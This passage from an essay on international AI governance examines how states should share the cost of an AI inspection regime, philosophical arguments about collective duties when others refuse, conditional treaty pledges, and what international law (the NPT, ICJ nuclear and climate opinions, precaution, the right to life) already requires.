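| Basis for the shares | Host state | Rich state without developers | Poor state |
|---|---|---|---|
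| Protection received | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Ability to pay | 60 | 38 | 2 |
| Contribution to the risk | 95 | 5 | 0 |

Here the host state owes the most on every basis, so it can't reasonably wait for everyone to agree on which to use before it contributes anything. But its share on the first basis could fall to zero if the burden of the limits were subtracted from the protection it received.

Dividing the cost by protection received fits the argument from fairness best. But it may charge a poor state more because its hospitals are weak and an epidemic would hit it harder, and that is a strange reason to increase its share. Dividing the cost by ability to pay avoids this problem, but it charges the rich state 38 for a danger that comes mostly from another country's companies.

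Contribution to the risk seems the fairest basis for deciding what host states owe, but it can't be the only one. Barry and Lawford-Smith report the philosopher Gerhard Øverland's objection that, if duties to repair harm always came first, people would have to help somebody whose minor complaint they had caused rather than a stranger in desperate need. It is also hard to say what counts as contributing. For example, a country whose firms pay for frontier models helps keep the developers in business, even if it trains no models itself.

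A sensible compromise might charge host states for inspections of their own developers and divide the remaining costs by ability to pay. But states could disagree with this in good faith and still leave the regime underfunded. If each of the three paid the lowest figure in its column, they would contribute 50, 5 and 0, leaving the regime 45 short. *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group* warns that reasonable disagreement can give people conflicting duties to contribute, and may even undermine their collective duty altogether. An imperfect formula that states accept would therefore be more useful than three good ones they can't agree on.

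### What a state can contribute

Money is only one kind of contribution, and some of the others are more useful when the rest of the world holds back.

| Contribution | Example | Who can give most | What it achieves if others hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Inspectors' salaries | Rich states | Little, unless a fund returns it |
| Expertise | Methods for testing models | States with testing institutes or strong universities | Better tests for anyone who uses them |
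| Diplomacy | Hosting talks, drafting terms | States that other governments trust | Some knowledge of what others would accept |
| Inspection rights | Access to models and data centres | Host states | Evidence about one country's models |
| Restraint | Limits on training | Host states | Less danger from one country, perhaps at the price of its lead |

Even a small state that owes little money can contribute diplomacy, as Barbados did when it hosted November's summit. But only the states where data centres are located can give inspectors the right to enter them. Norway can't grant access to a data centre in Texas, however much it pays.

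In *Distributing States' Duties*, Collins (2016) accepts that states can have duties of their own, because they have clear membership rules and ways of making decisions, but she points out that their members bear the burden of fulfilling those duties. Restraint would mostly affect AI companies' workers and investors, while a contribution to the inspectorate would come from taxpayers. A government could therefore do its fair share internationally but still divide the burden unfairly among its own people.

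### Valentini's argument

Valentini (2021) argues in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances* that the duty to create just institutions requires least where many states refuse to build them, even though it seems most urgent there. She writes about distributive justice, which concerns people's claims to resources and opportunities, but much of her reasoning also applies to protection from dangerous AI.

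She starts by distinguishing justice from beneficence, the duty to help others with what is one's own. Jenny runs a food-delivery company, and Carl is a disabled customer who depends on her deliveries and has paid for them. Jenny owes Carl the food as a matter of justice, so he can demand it and the state can make her deliver it. If Carl is instead a hungry stranger whom Jenny meets abroad, she acts wrongly by ignoring him, but he can only ask for her help and should be grateful if she gives it.

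No single person can secure everyone's claims to resources, because doing so takes the power to determine what many other people do. Institutions such as states can have that power. Justice therefore gives individuals the less direct duty of doing their fair share to build the right institutions or reform existing ones.

Valentini then considers a case where some people don't do their share. Classes at a university get cancelled whenever a lecturer is away, because the contracts are rigid. All the staff ought to work for better contracts, but 30% of them do nothing. The other 70% could still succeed with some extra effort. In Valentini's view, the students can complain about the 30%, but not about the lecturers who did their share and stopped there. Justice would require more of those lecturers only if they had promised it, or if covering for colleagues were already part of their job.

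States can't have roles in an institution they are still trying to create. So if Denmark fails to do its share of building just global institutions, justice doesn't require the United States to make up the difference, even if it could easily do so. Valentini doesn't think UN membership changes this, since the UN is a loose organisation whose members have never agreed to cover for one another.

When most states refuse to contribute, justice may require nothing of the rest. Valentini imagines a small country that delays work on its own infrastructure to help pay for just global institutions. Its partners then pull out, and the money is wasted. She thinks the country had no duty to set the money aside if this outcome was obvious in advance.

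Together, these claims imply that a single refusal could cancel every state's duty of justice, unless the remaining states expected one another to pay more than their share for some other reason. The ten states need 60 for the regime and owe 6 each. If one refuses, the other nine could still build the regime by paying about 6.67 each, but on Valentini's view, justice doesn't require the extra 0.67. Without it, their payments total 54, which buys nothing, so justice wouldn't require those payments either.

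Valentini thinks states often have a reason to act even when others hold back, because beneficence can require what justice does not. In her view, doubt about whether others will contribute doesn't excuse a state from trying. It is excused only if it is foreseeable with a high degree of certainty that the effort will be pointless. A state may owe even a pointless effort if it helped to cause the injustice and has no better way of expressing regret. And a state that saves money because others refuse can afford to do more good elsewhere. A government that would have paid for AI inspectors, for example, might owe more towards preparing hospitals for an engineered pandemic.

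She adds that a state may reasonably expect its efforts to have little effect unless it is as influential as China or the United States. For AI, those two states therefore have the weakest excuse for holding back, and their refusal does the most to excuse others. The excuse is weaker still when the contribution is restraint, because a state that limits the developers it hosts is not only helping to build an institution but also ceasing to endanger people abroad, and it can do some of that alone.

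### Taking up other states' shares

Zofia Stemplowska argues that when somebody is in dire need, people can have an enforceable duty to take up the slack, which means doing what others have left undone. Suppose that ten children are drowning in a lake and ten adults could each save one. If one adult easily saves all ten, the other nine have nobody left to save. Their duty has disappeared, so it must have depended on what remained to be done, rather than being a fixed duty to save one child each. If a duty can shrink because others do more, it is hard to see why it couldn't grow because they do less.

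Anja Karnein gives a different reason, which is that what people owe someone in need is separate from how they should treat others who share the duty. It may be unfair that one rescuer has to do another's share, and the other may still be responsible for it, but neither fact determines what the first rescuer owes the person in need.

*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* argues that those who hold back wrong both the people they fail to help and those who step in for them, who are left with an extra burden. If six of ten states pay for the whole regime, they still gain from it, so the extra payment is easy to justify, and they can demand that the other four repay them.

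Valentini agrees that taking up the slack can be a duty, even a weighty one, but she disagrees with Stemplowska about who may demand it. Suppose France has done its share and then pays for extra inspectors because Italy won't. On both views, France ought to pay. On Valentini's view, Kenyans should be grateful to France, and their complaint is against Italy. If they forced France to pay, they would wrong France somewhat, even if the emergency justified using force, and they ought to apologise. On Stemplowska's view, Kenyans could demand the extra help because France owes it to them.

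How much extra a state must do is less clear. *The limits of nonideal duties* notes that defences of taking up the slack tend to leave this out, and it argues that fair shares can help to set the limit. One limit is practical, since France can pay Italy's contribution to the regime but can't take up America's share of restraint. Closing every French AI laboratory would not slow an American one.

### The blocked cave

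In Valentini's most troubling case, a boulder blocks the entrance to a cave and traps a couple inside. Tourists picnicking outside could easily move it together, but one person pushing alone would be useless and might do harm. None of them is willing to help, and each knows that the others are unwilling too. By the time a rescue team arrives, the couple have brain damage from lack of oxygen.

Valentini accepts that each tourist can say pushing would have been pointless because the others wouldn't push. She thinks the tourists are bad people, but that none of them violated a duty to help move the boulder, because they had that duty only if the others would help too. She compares them to Jack, who wouldn't save a drowning child even if it were easy, but who never comes across one. Jack lacks virtue, but he isn't responsible for any child's death.

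The comparison isn't quite convincing, because Jack's indifference never affects a child, while each tourist's unwillingness helps make it pointless for the others to push.

In *Prime Justice*, Estlund (2017) raises the same problem with two doctors. A patient will die without an operation. Dr Slice could cut and Dr Patch could stitch the wound, but both are going golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, because without stitches the patient would die in agony. Patch has nothing to stitch. It seems wrong to leave the patient to die. It also seems that nothing is wrong unless somebody has a duty to act differently, and that neither doctor has such a duty. These three claims can't all be true.

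Estlund left the puzzle open in that paper, but he has since suggested that morality can require a combination of acts, such as Slice cutting and Patch stitching, without requiring anything of either doctor alone. This would explain the feeling that something has gone wrong in the cave, but it gives little help to a foreign minister deciding what to do.

Goodin (2012), in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, is stricter with people like the tourists. Other people's unwillingness excuses only those who would have done their part if the others had, so it can't excuse anyone when all are unwilling. By this standard, the United States can't defend its refusal to limit AI by pointing to China's unless it would accept limits if China did, and the same goes for China.

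A natural tendency to refuse does not excuse governments either. Estlund imagines Bill, who says he is too selfish to make himself take out his rubbish. Bill still ought to take it out, and his excuse would be no better if many other people shared it.

*What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (Pinkert 2015) gives a fuller account of what willingness involves. In the paper's example, Ann and Ben each own a factory with 100 workers, on opposite banks of a river. A community of 100 people lives by fishing downstream. Waste from one factory is enough to kill all the fish, and a factory that produces cleanly while the other pollutes will go out of business. The table shows how many people keep their livelihoods.

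| | Ben produces cleanly | Ben pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann produces cleanly | 300 | 100 |
| Ann pollutes | 100 | 200 |

As in a stag hunt, Ann and Ben should each cooperate only if the other is likely enough to. If Ann doesn't know what Ben will do, producing cleanly has the better expected result if the chance that he will too is above one third. If she knows that he will pollute, she also knows that switching would put her workers out of work and save no fish, so Pinkert thinks that she acts rightly by polluting. But if she would pollute even if Ben stopped, something is wrong with her as a moral agent. She ought to be someone who would produce cleanly if he did.

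So far, this view faults Ann's character but not her conduct, which is close to what Valentini says about the tourists. It becomes more demanding when Ann and Ben can talk. Their best option is then to agree to produce cleanly and give each other confidence that they will. If they could have talked but still pollute, Pinkert concludes that at least one of them has fallen short. Governments can nearly always talk, so they can rarely blame a failure on having had to guess what others would do.

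Collins holds that members of an unorganised group can have a duty to take steps towards turning it into one that can act, as Vuko Andrić explains in Campbell and Torpman's *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024). A tourist wouldn't have to push the boulder alone, but might have to ask who was willing to help and suggest where everyone should push.

Andrić asks why anyone should help organise a group that has no duty until it is organised. Making a promise creates a duty to keep it, but that duty is no reason to make the promise. The cave example suggests that the tourists should organise because the couple need help whether or not they do, and organising is how the tourists can give it.

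A state might call a conference, pay for a small secretariat and propose a voting rule. These steps can be worthwhile even if no other state has started. If the others still refuse to cooperate, the state has lost some money and its officials' time, but it has a much better claim to the excuse that Goodin allows.

### How likely must success be?

Many efforts are neither pointless nor sure to succeed. In the ten-state example, the regime needs six states to pay 10 each, and each of the ten would gain 15 from it. Suppose states must pay in advance and can't get their money back. A state's payment then changes the outcome only if exactly five of the other nine pay. Let *p* be the chance of that.

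A state that counts only its own gain should contribute if 15 × *p* is more than 10, which means *p* must be above two thirds. If it counts every state's gain equally, it should contribute if 150 × *p* is more than 10, which lowers the threshold to about 7%. Many governments would fall in between. One that gave other countries' gains a fifth of the weight of its own should contribute if *p* is above about 24%. A poor state might reasonably require a higher *p*. If losing 10 hurt it as much as losing 30 would hurt the others, its threshold would be 20% even if it counted every state's gain equally.

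The value of *p* is harder to determine. As a simple case, suppose that each of the other nine states is equally likely to pay and that they decide independently.

| Chance that each other state pays | Chance that one payment is decisive (*p*) | Expected result for the payer | Expected result for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | −10.0 | −9.9 |
| 30% | 7.4% | −8.9 | +1.0 |
| 50% | 25% | −6.3 | +26.9 |
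| 70% | 17% | −7.4 | +15.7 |
| 90% | 0.7% | −9.9 | −8.9 |

A purely self-interested state never contributes in this case, because *p* never rises above 26%. A state that counts everyone's gain contributes whenever it estimates the others' chance of contributing at between about 29% and 80%. It can have good reason to contribute even if it thinks the regime will probably fail.

One payment makes almost no difference at 10%, where the regime will almost certainly fail anyway, or at 90%, where it will almost certainly succeed without the payment. Valentini excuses a state only if others' non-compliance is what makes its contribution pointless. Her excuse therefore applies only at 10%, and a state that withholds its payment at 90% is free-riding.

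Real governments influence one another's decisions, which can make going first more worthwhile. If a state contributes quietly when each of the others has a 30% chance of contributing, the regime has about a 10% chance of success. If the state's example raises each of those chances to 50%, the regime's chance of success rises to 50% too. The United States or China could probably expect this effect, but a small country that nobody imitates could not.

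### Pledges that wait for others

States don't have to risk wasting their money if they can promise to pay only when enough others do. Suppose each of the ten states may sign a pledge that takes effect once six have signed, with the signatories sharing the cost equally. If too few sign, nobody pays. A state that counts everybody's gain should sign if there is any chance that its signature will matter, because nothing is wasted if it doesn't. A state that counts only its own gain might still refuse, hoping that six others will sign without it, but it can no longer give the fear of wasting its money as a reason.

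Valentini thinks people should signal that they are willing to do their share unless signalling is clearly pointless. Otherwise states that are privately willing may take one another's silence for refusal, and each will conclude that it owes nothing. Pinkert suggests a conditional pledge for arms dealers who could supply a warlord, in which each dealer signs a contract not to sell if a given number of others sign the same contract. He admits that a duty to make one's willingness known needs more defence, especially where doing so is burdensome, but a conditional pledge keeps the burden small.

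The number of signatures required makes a big difference.

| Signatures needed | Each signatory pays | Each signatory gains | Each outsider gains | Refusals the plan can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 8 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 15 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | (none) | 0 |

If all ten states must sign before the regime takes effect, none can free-ride, and self-interest alone gives each a reason to join. But any one state can then block the regime or demand a special favour for its signature. A threshold of six makes such obstruction harder, but it lets up to four states benefit without joining.

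A government can also abuse conditional pledges. If it promised to limit its AI developers once every other country had done the same, it would give up nothing and would not reassure other states. A conditional pledge is evidence of willingness only if others could realistically meet the condition and everyone could check that they had.

Someone has to draft a conditional pledge and ask governments to sign it. In *On the Possibility of Ex-Ante Constrained Maximization*, Eroğlu (2026) argues that acting first towards a public good can be rational where no central authority allocates resources, and that those who benefit are then obliged to cooperate in return. A government that isn't sure others will do so can still sign, because its commitment is conditional on theirs.

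The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also depended on enough others joining. It was due to take effect on 1 January 1989, provided that at least eleven parties, together accounting for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986, had ratified it. States met these conditions in time. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals ten more years to comply.

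The consumption rule was the more important of the two conditions. Eleven small countries couldn't have brought the treaty into force by themselves, so no country had to give up the chemicals while most of the big consumers kept using them. A few minor consumers also couldn't block the treaty by refusing to join.

An AI treaty could similarly take effect only once its members account for a set share of frontier development. The draft agreement with thresholds of 20% of world GDP and population could take effect with neither the United States nor China. A threshold based on development would be harder to meet without them. For example, the United States, China and South Korea produced 102 notable models in 2025. If only those models counted and the threshold were two thirds, or 68 models, the United States and South Korea would fall one short without China, with 67 between them.

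Counting models measures danger much less well than counting tonnes of a chemical, and a government could hide a project that it didn't want counted. States might therefore add a condition that no limits apply until inspectors have confirmed their access in each host country. Norway could ratify such a treaty at once, and the United States could ratify it without having to restrain its developers until China had joined too. The limits might not take effect for years, so it would make sense to attach the condition only to restraint and other burdensome commitments. States can share testing methods and incident reports in the meantime.

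## What international law already requires

States sometimes have a legal duty to try to reach an agreement, so Norway could have obligations even though no AI treaty exists yet. The calls of 2026 created no such duty. If older law did, part of the duty to help build the regime would already bind governments, including those that reject the arguments from fairness and justice.

### Four legal duties

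Discussions of international cooperation often run together four duties that ask for very different things.

| Duty | What a state must do | What it would achieve for AI |
|---|---|---|
| To cooperate | Share information, consult others and look for a joint response | Some joint effort, perhaps much weaker than the regime |
| To negotiate in good faith | Take part in talks on a set subject and genuinely try to agree | Talks on the regime, which may fail |
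| To conclude an agreement | Continue until there is an agreed text | A treaty, though some states may stay out |
| To join an agreement | Accept the treaty's obligations | A regime that binds the state |

A state can make an honest effort to cooperate or negotiate regardless of what other states do, but it can't conclude an agreement alone. International law rarely requires a state to join an agreement, because treaties bind only the states that consent to them.

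The United Nations Charter supports the weakest of these duties. Article 1 lists cooperation on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems among the UN's purposes. In Articles 55 and 56, members pledge to act, jointly and separately, to solve problems of this kind, including health problems. An epidemic engineered with the help of AI would clearly qualify. But the Charter doesn't specify what members must do about any particular problem, and a government could say that it already cooperates by attending the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

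The history of disarmament shows how little such general language can achieve. The Charter gives the General Assembly and the Security Council roles in disarmament, and in 1954 the Assembly unanimously called for work on a convention to ban nuclear weapons completely. States didn't adopt a treaty banning them until 2017.

### A promise to negotiate

Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits each party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a broader treaty to disarm all countries under strict international control. That system of control did not exist when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and it still does not. A legal duty to help build a missing AI regime would therefore look much like Article VI.

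The International Court of Justice (1996) interpreted Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty broadly. The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges couldn't decide whether it does when a state's survival is at stake, but they went on to consider disarmament, which the Assembly's question hadn't mentioned. They found unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament and "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations. In their view, Article VI requires states to achieve a precise result, nuclear disarmament, by negotiating in good faith.

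This is hard to apply to a single country. If Britain negotiates sincerely and Russia refuses, there will be no disarmament, but it would be odd to say Britain has broken the law. A more sensible reading is that each state must aim at the result and may not treat the talks as an end in themselves. A government that attended every meeting and blocked every proposal would then be in breach.

The Court said that the obligation "formally concerns" the treaty's parties, then 182 states, but that disarmament realistically needs every state to cooperate. This left unclear whether countries outside the treaty, such as India and Pakistan, have the same duty under customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

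According to Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026), the Court's finding that no comprehensive ban existed, together with Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, led the General Assembly to open negotiations on a ban. The resulting Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in January 2021. But no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it binds only countries that have no nuclear weapons. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have much the same weakness.

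No treaty requires states to negotiate over AI in the way that Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them to negotiate over nuclear disarmament, but states could write one. Governments would find it much easier to accept a short treaty promising to negotiate limits, inspections and a body to act on breaches than to accept the regime itself. Such a treaty would still be stronger than the September call, which asks governments only to explore creating an institution. The drafters should include a deadline, which Article VI lacks. It took effect in 1970 and refers only to ending the arms race "at an early date".

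### The Marshall Islands go to court

Between 1946 and 1958, the United States repeatedly tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory under its administration. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, by then independent, filed cases against the nine states it believed had nuclear weapons, accusing them of failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament as international law required.

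Six of the Marshall Islands' nine cases on nuclear disarmament never started, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both accept its authority, and China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States did not. India, Pakistan and Britain had accepted it in general declarations. The Marshall Islands asked the judges to order Britain to comply within a year with its obligation to pursue disarmament negotiations, if necessary by starting them itself.

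In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the International Court of Justice dismissed the Marshall Islands' case against Britain on the first of Britain's five objections, that no legal dispute existed when the islands filed the case. For a dispute to exist, Britain had to have known, or could not have been unaware, that the islands accused it of breaking the law. In 2013 the islands' foreign minister had only urged nuclear states to "intensify efforts". In February 2014 their delegation told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing in their legal obligations, but Britain wasn't there and the statement didn't describe Britain's conduct. The judges also thought the two countries' opposing votes on a General Assembly disarmament resolution were weak evidence of a legal dispute, since a resolution can contain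 many different propositions.

The judges split eight to eight, and the President's casting vote decided the case for Britain, so the Court never considered whether Britain had negotiated in good faith. The cases against India and Pakistan failed on the same day for the same reason. In *A Recent Nuclear Weapons Fiasco by the International Court of Justice*, Alvarez-Jimenez accused the Court of bowing to the nuclear powers. The criticism seems fair, at least of the result, because Britain had plainly rejected the islands' view by the time the judges ruled.

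A country that wanted to bring a similar case about AI could avoid this mistake by first telling the other government in writing exactly what it had done wrong. Establishing jurisdiction would be harder, since the two states that host most frontier developers both declined to appear in 2014.

Two of Britain's other objections would also matter for AI. Britain argued that the Court shouldn't decide the case without the other nuclear states, whose interests were at stake, and that a judgment would have no practical consequence. Both objections resemble the excuse that one state's effort is pointless when others won't do their part. The Court did not rule on either, so the case doesn't settle whether that excuse is legally valid.

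### The climate opinion

In July 2025 the Court unanimously issued an advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion isn't binding, but Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* notes that it carries substantial legal, political and moral weight. It is more useful for AI than the nuclear opinion in one respect, because the duties it describes apply even to states that never signed a climate treaty.

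States have two main duties. A state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to the environment, and it must cooperate with other states to protect the environment. The judges trace the duty to cooperate to the UN Charter, a 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, and many environmental agreements. They link the two duties because states acting separately may achieve nothing meaningful.

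Under the opinion, states don't have to conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action. They may not treat their contributions as entirely voluntary and beyond scrutiny. If existing treaties are no longer adequate, the duty to cooperate helps determine whether states must do more, which can include agreeing on new treaty obligations.

Staying out of the climate treaties therefore doesn't free a state from these duties. A non-member may meet them by cooperating with the members in an equivalent way. If it doesn't, it has the "full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply with customary law. Members can usually cite their compliance with the treaties as evidence.

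The International Court of Justice found that the customary rules on harm across borders apply to climate change. Just Security's *ICJ climate advisory opinion* reports that the Nordic countries and others had argued that these rules didn't reach such a global problem. The Court also held that states owe their climate obligations to the international community as a whole, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains, so a country can object to a breach even if it hasn't suffered special damage.

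### Does the duty to cooperate cover AI?

A lawyer could fairly easily extend this reasoning to AI. The Charter's language isn't limited to the environment, and the duty to prevent harm has a broader origin. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the Court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. If a government's companies publicly warn that their products could help terrorists build biological weapons, that government would struggle to claim it didn't know of the danger.

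The duty to prevent environmental harm requires states to regulate private companies, assess risks, and sometimes warn and consult other countries. States must also look for the scientific information they need, as far as their resources allow. If the duty to prevent harm also covered AI, the United States would have to find out what its developers' models can do and tell other governments about serious dangers. It wouldn't require Kenya to build a testing institute that it can't afford.

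But the Court found a customary duty to protect the environment after decades of treaties, declarations and practice. There is much less of this for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a binding convention on AI in May 2024, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out that it doesn't specifically address the danger of extinction. Most of the other texts are voluntary, and governments usually choose voluntary texts to avoid legal obligations.

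The science is also less settled for AI than for the climate. The judges relied on the risk to the climate being "indisputably established" to justify a strict standard of care, and the risk of losing control over AI is not established to that degree. The judges also said that a court can't anticipate law that states haven't yet made. A careful judge could therefore accept that states must exchange information about dangerous AI and still refuse to find a duty to negotiate binding limits.

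### From precaution to a duty to regulate

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, takes a different route. Its argument has five steps:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but they can't rule it out, and extinction would be irreversible.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.
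3. This is a general principle of international law and isn't confined to the environment.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies, and precaution is part of that duty.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The appeal to human rights is partly tactical, because courts and committees already exist to hear human rights complaints, whereas the Marshall Islands struggled to find a court that would hear its complaint. This advantage is smallest for complaints against the states where the AI developers are based. China has signed but not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has ratified it but doesn't let individuals complain to the committee that monitors it.

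The claim that precaution is a general principle of law has decent support in environmental law. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, and held that a state fails in its duty of care if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The claim is much weaker outside environmental law. The paper's own footnotes cite a World Trade Organization panel that in 2006 found the debate still open, and a legal scholar who thinks the principle applies only to the environment.

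The climate opinion supports a narrower version of step 3. The Court treated precaution as a guide to interpreting and applying other rules, and agreed that states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. On this view, precaution makes an existing duty stricter but doesn't create one. The argument can still work with this narrower version, because the right to life supplies the duty in step 4.

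Critics also object that precaution ignores how AI could benefit people. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that regulation now would sacrifice definite benefits to avoid speculative harms. The paper replies that "cost-effective" means choosing the cheapest way to reduce a danger, not showing that the benefits exceed the costs. This is a correct reading of the words, but it leaves open how much a government should spend on safety, since even the cheapest way of making extinction almost impossible might be ruinously expensive.

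The European Court of Human Rights has held that the right to life requires governments to regulate dangerous activities, such as operating a waste tip or a reservoir near people's homes. Its standard covers licensing, operation, security and supervision, and would suit AI laboratories well. But engineers understand how waste tips explode and reservoirs flood, so these cases give little guidance on whether the right to life covers a danger whose existence experts dispute.

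The paper's better example is a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia. The UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life that rising seas would pose in 10 to 15 years, but found that Australia had not violated the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islanders. A government could also argue that there is still time to act on AI, at least until it became clear that waiting would make protection impossible.

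**Does the duty reach people abroad?** The paper relies mainly on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which said in 2017 that states can be responsible when activities on their territory cause significant damage to people abroad. According to the paper, this "clearly" applies to AI. Other authorities are more restrictive. The main treaty on civil and political rights protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Past decisions have extended this protection to people abroad when a state exercises jurisdiction over them, but the climate opinion left open exactly when a state does so. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights declined to hear a climate claim by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries because the applicants weren't under those countries' jurisdiction.

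This gap matters less than it seems for human extinction, because the American government couldn't protect Americans from a loss of control that would kill everyone without protecting everyone else too. The gap is more serious for smaller disasters. If a model trained in California helped criminals shut down hospitals in Nairobi, the patients might have no human rights claim against the United States. Kenya might have a better claim, because states owe the duty to prevent cross-border harm to each other, regardless of who has jurisdiction over the victims.

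The largest gap is whether a duty to regulate at home implies a duty to build something international. The paper leaves open what form regulation should take and discusses cooperation only briefly. It cites a 2001 order in which the Law of the Sea tribunal told Britain and Ireland that "prudence and caution" required them to exchange information about a British nuclear fuel plant. That duty, between two neighbours and about one plant, is far narrower than a duty to build a worldwide inspectorate.

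The paper needs a stronger link because it describes states as being in an arms race that none can slow down alone. If that is true, telling each government to regulate its own companies won't be enough. The climate opinion suggests such a link. A government must use the means reasonably available to prevent harm, and if it can't do so alone, those means include seeking other states' help. For a country without frontier developers, international rules may be almost the only useful means it has.

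This revised argument leads to a duty to seek cooperation, and states can cooperate without a new institution. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new bodies, notes that many legal scholars think existing law covers AI and states should simply apply it.

If they are right, a government could accept every step of the argument and still see no need for the regime. But it would have to explain who would inspect the developers and what would happen when developers broke the rules.

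### What the law can lend to the moral arguments

None of this law proves that a moral duty exists, because the law can be unjust or out of date, and whether states ought to obey it is itself a moral question. But it does weaken the objection that nobody can owe anything towards an institution that doesn't exist, since governments have accepted such a duty in Article VI. A sceptic can reply that they owe it only because they promised. That reply is harder to make against the climate opinion, which requires an effort at collective action even from states that have promised nothing.

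The opinion fits the argument from justice better than the argument from fairness. The judges based the duty to cooperate on states' shared interest in the climate and the risk that separate efforts would fail to prevent serious harm, not on what each state gains from the others' restraint. A state therefore couldn't escape the duty by showing that it would lose more than it gained.

Climate law also offers some guidance on fair shares, since it expects more from states that have contributed more to the problem and from those that can afford to do more. This resembles the compromise of charging host states for their own developers and dividing other costs by ability to pay. However, the Court found that the polluter-pays principle wasn't part of the law that applied between states on climate change, so a poor country can't simply cite it to make the United States pay for AI inspections.

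International law gives the least support to the cooperation premise. A rival's legal duty doesn't reassure a government if no court can hear the case and no inspector can check what the rival is doing. Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has required the United States, Russia and Britain to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith for more than half a century, and all three still have nuclear weapons.

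Good faith is still a useful standard, even for people who care only about the moral question. When governments discuss the Manchester Compact in 2027, others can ask whether each government has made a proposal, answered the proposals it received and given reasons for what it rejected. A government that has done none of these things can hardly blame others for the lack of a regime. Even a government that has done them all may still have a duty to do more than negotiate.
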